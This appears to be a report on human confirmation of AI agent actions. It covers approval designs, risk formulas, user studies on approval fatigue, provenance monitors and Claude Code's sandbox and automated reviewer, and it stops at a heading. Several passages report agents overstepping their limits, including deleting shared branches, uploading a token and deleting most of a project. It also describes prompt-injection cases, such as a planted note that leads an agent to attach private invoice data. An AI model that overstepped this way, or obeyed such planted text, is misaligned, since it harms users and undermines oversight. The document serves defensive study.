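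Gemini hands the browser over to the user at sign-in and account sign-up pages. For people in the United States, Google also lets its password manager fill in saved logins on sites the user has approved, without showing the password to the model. Both arrangements protect the password, but the contents of the account need other safeguards. Users can clear saved logins from the remote browser afterwards, which at least stops a later task from starting with the same access.

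In Duet, the user instead types the password into a form in the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it straight to Duet's cloud browser. Anthropic warns that attackers could imitate this form. A genuine one appears only in the Claude app or on claude.ai, and only during a sign-in the user started. Takeovers therefore give phishers something new to copy, so users need to know in advance when and where to expect a real one.

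Developers don't agree on how an agent should handle each kind of action. When a task requires a new account, Duet asks the user for approval, while Gemini hands the browser to the user. Duet's approach is less work, but Gemini's lets the user read what the site requests before agreeing to it.

### Confirming or editing in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers two forms of human approval in Amazon Bedrock Agents, its service for building agents. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates them with an assistant that manages employees' time off. The assistant looks up an employee's remaining days without asking, but the employee should confirm before it books or cancels leave, because those actions change a database.

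With the first method, user confirmation, Bedrock sends the developer's application the name of the function the agent would call and the values it would use, such as three days of leave from a certain date. The application shows these to the employee, who confirms or rejects them. With the second, return of control, the agent prepares the request but doesn't execute it. The employee sees an editable form, and the application submits the final version. An employee who notices that the leave starts on a Sunday can correct the date in the form, whereas with user confirmation they would have to reject the request and explain the mistake to the agent.

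In AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information*, control passes to the developer, whose application then has to carry out the action. In a Gemini takeover, by contrast, the user operates the website.

If people can edit a request, the application also has to check their changes, because the agent has already finished its own checks. Suppose an employee has five days of leave left and asks for three. The agent checks the balance and returns control to the application, and the employee then changes the three to 100. The application has to reject the new number. Return of control takes more work to build than confirmation, and AWS recommends it where precision and user control justify the effort. Developers also have to apply it to a whole group of actions, whereas they can require confirmation for a single action.

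AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends confirmation as a defence against prompt injection. It warns that if the data an agent retrieves contains instructions, the agent will comply with them. Confirmation lets the user refuse the resulting action, though it doesn't stop the agent from complying. How well the user can judge what to refuse depends on how the developer chooses to display the request. For example, a box that reads "Update your leave?" without giving the dates would meet a requirement for confirmation but give users little protection.

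### When is an interruption worth it?

A short calculation can help a developer choose between running an action and asking about it. Let *p* be the chance that the action is unwanted, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *d* the chance that the user would catch it if asked, and *c* the cost of interrupting. Without a request, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a request, the user misses a share 1 − *d* of the unwanted actions, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*). Asking is better when

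*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

The numbers in these examples are invented. Suppose a payment has a 0.001 chance of being unwanted (*p*), an unwanted payment would lose the user $500 (*L*), the user would catch half of unwanted payments if asked (*d*), and each request takes 10 cents' worth of the user's time (*c*). Asking then prevents an expected loss of *p* × *L* × *d* = 0.001 × $500 × 0.5 = $0.25. This is more than $0.10, so the agent should ask. If reading a file could lose the user only $1 and the other numbers are the same, asking prevents an expected loss of $0.0005, so the agent should read the file without asking. With these values of *p*, *d* and *c*, asking is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds $200.

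The chance *p* that an action is unwanted depends on what the agent has read. An email to a colleague that could do $20 of damage gives $0.01 at *p* = 0.001, so the agent should send it. If the agent has just read a page written by a stranger and *p* rises to 0.02, the same email gives $0.20, and the agent should ask. A fixed list of actions that need approval can't make this distinction, so the agent will either ask too often in safe situations or fail to ask in dangerous ones.

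The value of *d* may fall as requests multiply, because people pay less attention to each one. Anthropic saw this in Claude Code and says of Duet that too many requests "teach people to tap through them". If *d* in the payment example fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the result would be $0.05, and the request would no longer be worth its 10-cent cost. An unnecessary request therefore costs more than the 10 cents for the interruption. Suppose the user approves ten such payments a day, and one extra request about something trivial lowers *d* from 0.50 to 0.49. The lost protection is 10 × 0.001 × $500 × 0.01 = $0.05 a day, in addition to the 10 cents.

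When an action fails the test, that doesn't always mean the agent should go ahead. Reading a file fails the test because little can go wrong. A large payment that users approve without looking also fails, but in the example above it still carries an expected loss of 50 cents each time. Asking for confirmation doesn't reduce that loss much, so the developer should find a safeguard that does, such as a spending limit or a takeover.

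The calculation may also explain why Duet refuses some actions outright. If a transfer could cost the user $50,000 and *p* is still 0.001, the expected loss without a confirmation request is $50. If the user would catch half of the bad transfers when asked, a request reduces the expected loss to $25. Few people would pay $25 to avoid making a transfer themselves. Anthropic hasn't published such a calculation, and legal considerations may matter as much.

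Developers will rarely know *p* or *d* precisely, and the formula leaves out the harm done when people refuse an action they wanted. The formula is most useful for comparing actions. A developer may not know whether a payment is 100 or 1,000 times riskier than a file read, but can be confident that it is much riskier.

### When to check a long task

The formula considers one action at a time. In a long task, an early mistake can ruin everything that follows, so the developer also has to decide how often the user should check progress. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a model for this in *When Should Users Check?*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026. They note that earlier models of when software should involve the user dealt with single decisions.

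They began by watching eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as planning a trip and editing an image. Seven of the eight disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. Participants typically checked whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, went through the steps from the beginning to find the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

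The model finds the checkpoints that minimise the expected time this takes. Step *k* succeeds with probability *p<sub>k</sub>*, and once one step fails, every later result is wrong too. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check at step *j*. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time to finish is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *t*<sub>confirm</sub> + *P*(*i*, *j*) × *T*\*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *t*<sub>diagnose</sub> + *t*<sub>correct</sub> + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *t*<sub>redo</sub> + *T*\*(*m* − 1)],

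where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *P*(*i*, *j*) is the chance that all those steps succeed, which is the product of their probabilities. *F*(*m*) is the chance that the first error occurs at step *m*, and *T*\*(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish from a verified step *j*. A distant checkpoint means fewer interruptions, but if something goes wrong, the user has more steps to search and the agent has more to redo. The program starts from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from every step.

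In one example, the five steps of a task have success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time. A user who has verified step 1 should check again after steps 2, 3 and 5, because the final two steps are reliable enough to check together.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end, and the agent made an error at the same point both times. The checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was 17.4% in shopping, 15.6% in Overcooked and 7.5% in image editing. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the checkpoints.

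Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error occurred early and about 2% when it occurred in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it occurred late. People also spent 38% less time on each confirmation because they had fewer steps to review.

The 13.54% probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because it comes from pairs of trials in which the agent always made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues gave each participant only one separate trial without an error. At the success rates they assumed, about a third of runs would contain no error, and checkpoints would only add time to those runs. More reliable agents would reduce the benefit further. A ten-step task succeeds about 35% of the time if each step has a 90% success rate, and about 90% of the time if each step has a 99% success rate.

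The model also needs changes before it can serve as a security measure. It accounts only for time and assumes that the agent can fix any error by redoing the step. Redoing a step can't recover a stolen file, so a check after the file has been sent is too late. The model also assumes that users always notice an error at a checkpoint (*d* = 1), but participants in the small first study failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include money and risk, and could require a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems. Developers could already do something similar by using the model to space out routine checks and always requesting confirmation before an irreversible action.

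### What the request has to show

To catch a bad action, the user needs to know what the agent will do and where, what exact content it will send or change, who will receive it, and what the effect will be. Duet's approval card covers most of this by showing the proposed action, its destination and its content, including the recipients. A request that only asked "Send an email to Maria?" would leave out the details an attacker is most likely to have changed, such as the attachment or a second recipient.

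These details should come from the software that will carry out the action, because the agent's own account may be wrong. The most common error Zhou and colleagues saw in their first study was a mismatch between the agent's account and what the software showed. In one case, the agent's list of steps said it had clicked on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. That was an ordinary mistake, but an attacker who controls an agent could produce one like it on purpose.

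An action's effect is the hardest part to show. A request to share a folder might correctly name the folder and the recipient but omit that the recipient will also see everything added later. Sometimes the effect also depends on the agent's much earlier actions, which no description of the next action would include.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the company's auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send email, and the file name is unremarkable. Someone who sees only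 this request has no reason to refuse it, yet approving it would send the data the user wanted to keep private.

A complete log would reveal the problem, but the user would have to find the relevant entry and connect it to the request. Hossain and colleagues designed an interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that makes this connection. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. Text directly above the buttons states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and the user can open the supporting log entries. The interface doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare it with the restriction.

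The statement comes from a monitor that records what the agent's tools actually do and ignores the agent's own description. When the agent writes a file *z*′ after reading the inputs *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z<sub>k</sub>*, the file's recorded ancestry *A*(*z*′) includes the ancestry of every input:

*A*(*z*′) ⊇ *A*(*z*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *A*(*z<sub>k</sub>*).

The raw rows therefore remain in the record even if the agent renames the file or copies it several times. Ancestry alone doesn't prove a violation, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from raw rows. The monitor has to compare how the agent derived the file with the user's restriction. It then classifies the action as allowed, a violation or, if part of the record is missing, unknown.

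Hossain and colleagues tested the interface with 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four designs to judge six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
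| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The ledger contained the same facts as the full log, so comparing the two designs shows the effect of organising those facts. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so organising the facts may have had no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with either design, perhaps because a single sentence can't explain such a chain.

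The ledger also takes longer to read. If a user's time is worth $30 an hour (an invented figure), each decision costs about 14 cents with the short description and 28 cents with the ledger. For the earlier $500 payment, the ledger's better detection is worth about 15 cents more, so the two designs are almost equal in value. For a $5,000 payment with the same *p*, the ledger is clearly better. A developer could reasonably use the short description for minor actions and the ledger for serious ones. However, the detection rates come from a test in which half the requests were unsafe, and people who rarely see an unsafe request may catch a smaller share of them.

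The monitor did well without a human. Hossain and colleagues gave it 120 scripted cases in which an agent was about to break a restriction. It flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. Of 120 harmless cases, it wrongly flagged 5 and returned "unknown" for 2 more. In a separate test, the researchers let the monitor block actions by two agents built on small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

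| Agent | Monitor blocking? | Attack runs with unsafe action | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

This result required a record of earlier events. Of the 80 scripted violations that depended on earlier events, the full monitor caught 69, while a version that kept no record caught only 16. When part of the record was missing, the monitor caught 51. Blocking every "unknown" in that situation reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. This limitation is serious because an agent connected to dozens of outside services will often lack a complete record.

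Hossain and colleagues conclude that the monitor should block clear violations itself. They suggest that a product could send uncertain cases to the user and state what evidence is missing. Users would then not have to judge requests that software can settle. However, a wrong or incomplete statement in the ledger could mislead users, and nobody has yet tested whether they would notice the error.

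### Nothing runs early, and nothing changes afterwards

Even a clear confirmation request is useless if material from an untrusted source can run before the user answers. Claude Code once had this flaw because it loaded a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic has fixed it and advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration as cautiously as a request from the internet.

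Automated runs need a different solution because there may be nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's older guide to Claude Code, the trust check is off when the program runs non-interactively. A company that uses such runs to review code from strangers therefore can't rely on the trust check, and should confine the runs to a sandbox that holds no credentials.

The action an agent takes must also match the one the user approved. Suppose the user agrees to send report.csv, and the agent replaces the file's contents before sending it. The name and recipient still match the request, but the user never saw the data being sent. Hossain and colleagues' design ties each approval to the exact details the user reviewed and checks again if they change. For a file, the system could store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents, and refuse to send anything that doesn't match it. For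 a purchase, the approval could include a maximum price, so that a shop can't charge more than the user agreed to.

If a user gives an agent standing permission to run a particular script and the agent can also edit that script, the permission covers whatever the agent writes there. The developer could cancel the permission whenever the script changes, or keep the script somewhere the agent can't edit it.

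The approval also has to come from the user. In Hossen's tests, browser agents clicked the buttons that gave outsiders access to an account, so a click on a web page's confirmation button may not prove that a person agreed. Duet keeps its approval card outside the model, so nothing the agent reads can be used to approve the request. If Duet's checks block a message for containing sensitive information, Duet can remove the information but must then submit the new version for approval.

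## How well do people judge the requests they are shown?

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful user will approve nearly all of them, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users clicked without looking.

Two programmers can have the same approval rate even if one catches every harmful request and the other catches none. Suppose each receives 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful (the numbers are invented). The first refuses all 5, plus 65 harmless ones that would have done the job clumsily. The second approves all 5 and refuses 70 harmless ones, so both have an approval rate of 93%.

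The useful measure is the share of harmful requests that people refuse (*d* in the earlier formula). Calculating it requires knowing which requests were harmful, either by investigating real ones afterwards or by planting some. The share of harmless requests that people approve is also needed, because someone who refuses everything will catch every attack but get no work done.

Hossain and colleagues found that people shown a short description approved 55.0% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of legitimate ones. At those rates, people would approve 91.5% of all requests if 5 in 1,000 were harmful. If they caught every harmful request and approved legitimate ones at the same rate, they would approve 91.2%. When harmful requests are rare, the overall approval rate therefore shows almost nothing about how well people catch them.

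Anthropic hasn't published the measurements behind its claim that users began paying less attention within weeks. The claim may well be right, but the 93% figure can't replace those measurements.

### New and experienced users

Anthropic also found that experienced Claude Code users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often.

On a favourable reading, these users have learned that a request to run one command shows little about whether the whole task is going well, so they let individual steps run, watch the overall direction and step in when the agent goes off track.

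The less favourable reading is that experienced users have replaced a check before each action with one that often comes after it. Interrupting works well when an agent is restructuring a program badly, but it can't recover a password that the agent has already sent to a stranger. The user also has to notice that something is wrong, which Anthropic expects to get harder as people run several agents at once. Experienced users may interrupt more because more goes wrong when nobody checks the steps in advance.

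The comparison is also between different people. Those who stay with the product may have been less cautious from the start, or may give the agent longer tasks with more chances to interrupt. To tell which reading is right, Anthropic would have to count how often experienced users stopped a harmful action in time.

An experiment with programmers gives some reason to doubt that practice with agents makes people better at checking them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the check but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

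Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with available results. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill in Python helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agent tools made no measurable difference. Knowing the work itself seems to help, which supports Anthropic's decision to ask programmers, but not office workers, to judge commands.

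People were more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

The experiment tested ordinary bugs in finished code, not attacks or approval requests. But a programmer who relies on interrupting an agent also needs to notice problems in work that looks fine.

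### What 290 reports of damaged files can show

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

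Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any damage.

User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, fewer than the model's behaviour (168) or the software around the model (218). A report can have several causes. Of the 105, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative requests, so at least six involved both.

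Nobody judged a request in the 80 cases, so they don't show how well people do it. Some users had turned on "YOLO mode", in which the agent runs every action without asking. Zhong and colleagues explain that users who leave it off can face hundreds of requests in a session. Switching off a protection for one task can create a lasting risk. In a related case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deletions so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

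The 31 cases are closer to failures of judgement, though the user often had little information to judge by. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. In another example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex showed a single line of several chained commands, and one option was to approve it and never be asked again about `sed -i`, which edits files. By choosing that option, a user in a hurry could give Codex standing permission to edit other files.

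The collection can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without damage. People seldom post about an agent that caused no harm or a harmful request they refused, so the users' successes are missing too. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Codex for 61, which may reflect how many people use them and how each product collects complaints. Thefts that nobody notices are probably underrepresented.

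The reports also don't show that automatic approval makes damage more likely, though that is plausible. Automatic approval appears in 28% of the reports, but if 28% of all sessions also used it, it would look no riskier than any other setting.

The reports are better evidence of how bad the damage can be. Of the reports that made clear whether the files could be recovered, 40% described at least some permanent loss. Most users whose reaction is known noticed the harm immediately, but for many of them that was already too late.

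### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) tested whether people notice when a website is steering their agent. Dark patterns are designs that push visitors towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. They aren't prompt injection, because they don't contain commands for the agent, but the person watching the agent similarly has to notice the manipulation.

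The researchers built 16 imitation shopping, video and social media sites, each with one dark pattern, and first tested six agents on them. They chose the most careful agent, OpenAI's Operator, for the second part, in which 22 people did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight. To oversee it, participants watched recordings of Operator, which they could pause. They approved its actions by letting the recording continue and objected by skipping the task. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about manipulation.

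Tang and colleagues report that oversight made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show that avoidance rose in ten tasks, stayed at 100% in four, and fell in two. Much of the avoidance was also due to Operator, which had avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns by itself in the first part of the study. In the other five, it had stopped to ask the user, so those tasks are the best test of human judgement.

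| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful option selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| A confusingly worded question about data sharing | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to communicate or disclose something | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| An account that only appears to be compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |

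On average, people avoided 33% of these five when working alone and 54% when overseeing the agent. A pause at the right moment seems to help, but people still fell for nearly half even with a cautious agent. Each percentage in the rows comes from only about 11 people, so the averages are more reliable.

Some of the improvement came from general caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so avoided manipulations they hadn't identified. Every site in the study contained a dark pattern, so the results don't measure how many harmless tasks the same caution would have stopped.

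People also saw less of the page when watching an agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, because the overseers concentrated on whatever the agent had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." An ordinary confirmation request may have the same effect, since it shows only the action the agent chose.

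Handing the page to the user is only a partial safeguard. *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, a study of attacks that include instructions in a page's fine print, tested six agents and 39 people on 234 hostile web pages. The agents were highly vulnerable, but people also fell for many of the attacks.

### Approving what nobody asked for

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closer to testing everyday confirmation requests. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

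One group judged every action, and a second relied on an automated reviewer. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules did worst, letting through 148 of 245 unrequested actions, or 60%. The group that judged every action blocked about 20 percentage points more, which implies it let through roughly 40%. The rule writers decided little in advance, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They approved 133 of the 148 actions they let through by hand.

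This result counts against the idea that fewer requests automatically lead to better decisions. The rule-writers answered fewer requests than the other group (an average of 10.9 versus 18.0), yet approved more of what they should have questioned. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger. However, the groups differed in several ways, so Yan can't tell which difference mattered. An 18-action session is also too short to reproduce the fatigue that Anthropic describes.

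Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. A user can be pleased that an agent did something extra, and in Yan's scenario the agent overreached on its own, without an attacker. The same approvals would be more worrying if an attacker had proposed the actions.

People did much worse at noticing the compromised agent in Li and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, probably because they had to become suspicious on their own. Participants in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues were asked to approve or reject a particular action.

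Even so, Yan's figures probably overstate how well people judge requests in real products. As in Hossain and colleagues' test, requests that users should question were far more common than in ordinary use. An attacker can also have the agent present a harmful action in whatever way is most likely to win approval.

### Why people stop reading

Repetition is the most obvious cause of approval fatigue. Users learn from each harmless request that approving is safe, much as they do from repeated browser warnings. Refusing also stops the work immediately, while users usually cannot see the benefit of reading carefully.

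Trust grows for the same reason. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking the system's work at first and then deciding to "let it do it". Others checked less when they were short of time or didn't think the task mattered, and one watched YouTube while Codex worked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or busy they are.

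Skipping checks is often sensible, since checking a trivial action can take more effort than it saves. It becomes dangerous when a request that could cost $5,000 looks like the 999 before it, because the user may approve it out of habit. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they had knowingly decided to skip checks. Others realised only afterwards that they had skipped them, for example when an AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

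More informative requests can tire people more. On a standard workload questionnaire, Hossain and colleagues' participants rated the workload of the short description at 27.3 on average and that of the consent ledger at 43.0. A developer who used the ledger for every trivial action could tire people before a serious request appeared.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent not only tires people temporarily but also gradually weakens the abilities they need to supervise it.

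Their argument starts with the user's workload. Users have their own task to finish, and must also follow the agent's plan, read its output, and foresee the consequences of each action. The agent generates all this faster than anyone can review it, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Dissanayake and colleagues' results support this part of the argument well.

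Using agents may also erode people's skills. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same to happen with agents. The evidence for this is more indirect, as much of it comes from older forms of automation and from people using chatbots. Dissanayake and colleagues found that better programmers catch more defects, so losing skill would be dangerous, but their study covered only a single session and can't show that using agents causes such a loss.

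The last step is a feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train later models on it. If tired users approve requests that sound confident and are easy to skim, training could produce agents whose requests sound more confident and are easier to skim. Users would then check them even less closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't document a case of it in a deployed agent.

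People may learn to judge agents' requests better, as they learned to be sceptical of search results. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the two cases differ, because a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent expects them to authorise actions as it carries out a plan. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence of adaptation. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had turned out. However, practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain, and participants were no better at telling when they had missed something. Users of real agents also rarely get such quick feedback on what they approved.

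Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools, including better explanations, are part of the solution, but point out that no screen design can make up for hours of continuous reviewing. They also note that nobody has yet shown that alignment can remove the need for human oversight, and that training models on people's preferences depends on the judgement of the same tired reviewers.

### Planted tests, rotation and separate roles

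Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Some change the product, for example by asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or by presenting a finished unit of work for review all at once. Others change how an organisation works, by planting errors, scheduling breaks, rotating people between tasks, having them practise regularly without AI, and ensuring that the person who approves an action is not the one who benefits from it.

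The paper reports no trial of these remedies and calls for research to evaluate them. Researchers have tested a few related ideas with agents. Hossain and colleagues tested giving people better evidence at the moment of approval, and Zhou and colleagues tested well-timed checkpoints, though mainly for their effect on time. Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects to measure attention rather than to improve it. The visible failures in their study had only a short-lived effect, which suggests that an occasional planted error might not keep people alert for long.

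Planted requests are a promising way to measure vigilance because they would show what share of harmful requests people catch, which Anthropic's 93% figure does not. A company could occasionally show an employee a harmful request that the system will block whatever the employee answers, then explain the test. If someone catches half of harmful requests, 20 tests would give an estimate with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and 100 tests would reduce this to about 10. At one test a week, one person would take almost two years to reach 100 tests. A team of 50 could do so in two weeks, though the result would describe the team and not any one member.

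The tests would also need to resemble real attacks, or people would learn to spot the tests. Employees who know that tests are coming may pay more attention than they otherwise would. That would be welcome while it lasted, but the company couldn't assume that people who receive no tests are equally vigilant.

The time people spend on each request is a signal that is easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they resolved a silent defect (10.8 minutes, against 5.8), but fixing a defect also takes time. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who read the full log took longer than those who used the ledger and still approved more unsafe requests. So although a very quick approval is a reason for concern, taking longer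 doesn't prove that the user understood the request.

All such monitoring is also surveillance of employees. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a company could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. An employee who knows this may leave a request open for thirty seconds and then approve it without reading it.

Even an alert user who asked an agent to finish a report by five o'clock has a reason to approve whatever lets it continue. A colleague without that deadline can be stricter, but may not know what the user wanted and so may miss an action that is wrong only for that task. Having a colleague review requests takes extra time, so it makes most sense for rare, serious actions such as a large payment. Someone using a personal agent at home usually has no colleague to ask or to take the next shift.

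## How can an agent ask less often without losing protection?

If an agent asks less often, users can give each request more attention, but something else has to stop the harmful actions they no longer review. A sandbox limits the damage an unapproved action can do. An automated reviewer judges actions in the user's place, and permissions set in advance allow or block whole classes of actions. Many products now combine these methods.

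### What an 84% drop in requests measures

Anthropic reports that permission requests in Claude Code fell by 84% after it added the sandbox, because the agent now asks only when a command has to go beyond the sandbox's limits.

The figure counts interruptions but doesn't measure how much damage agents did before and after the change, or whether programmers judged the remaining requests any better. In principle, programmers could judge them better. Suppose 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the sandbox removes 840 harmless ones. Harmful requests would then make up about 3% of what the programmer sees instead of 0.5%, and the programmer could spend six times as long on each request without spending more time overall.

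That holds only if the requests the sandbox removes were harmless. An agent can still ruin the project it is working on, because the project is inside the sandbox. A sandbox around the project would have done little to help the Cursor user whose agent deleted 90% of it.

A sandbox also gets in the way when a task has to change something outside it, for example by publishing code or updating a shared database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Some users respond by switching off all permission requests, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Anthropic built auto mode mainly for these users.

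### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode, introduced in March 2026, replaces the user's approval with an automated reviewer. Anthropic designed it around cases where its own agents had overstepped with no attacker involved. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

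Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent starts by listing the branches. Fixed rules allow this without review because reading and searching can't change anything. They also allow actions the user has given standing permission for, with some exceptions, and edits to files inside the project. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier copies of the files.

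The agent then proposes a command that would delete every matching branch from the shared server. No rule allows this, so the command goes to a fast filter, a language model whose only output is whether to block it. Anthropic instructs the filter to err on the side of blocking. If the filter does not block the command, it runs.

If the filter flags the command, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. It checks the command against more than twenty blocking rules, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user authorised. Here it should block the command, because the deletion is irreversible and the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Most actions pass the fast filter, so Claude Code rarely has to wait for the slower check.

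After an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the decision. For example, it might delete only the local branches. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If it is running with no user to ask, it shuts down.

### What the reviewer doesn't receive

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the exact commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results its tools return.

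Removing the explanations prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, such as approving the deletion of branches the agent wrongly believes it created. Removing the tool results keeps hostile text in web pages and files from reaching the reviewer. If a planted instruction leads the agent to try to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer can still block the transfer because the user never asked for it.

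The reviewer also loses information it sometimes needs. If the agent proposes to cancel a computing job by its number, the reviewer has no way to check whether the number came from a list of the user's jobs or the agent made it up. When Anthropic gave the reviewer the full record, the reviewer performed worse on the overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

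Hostile text can still reach the agent itself, so a separate detector scans tool results and adds a warning to suspicious ones. To succeed, an attack has to get past this detector and then produce an action that the reviewer considers authorised.

When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the reviewer checks the task before the handoff, because the second agent's record will show the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it. The reviewer checks again when the work comes back, in case the second agent was compromised by something it read.

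### How often auto mode was wrong

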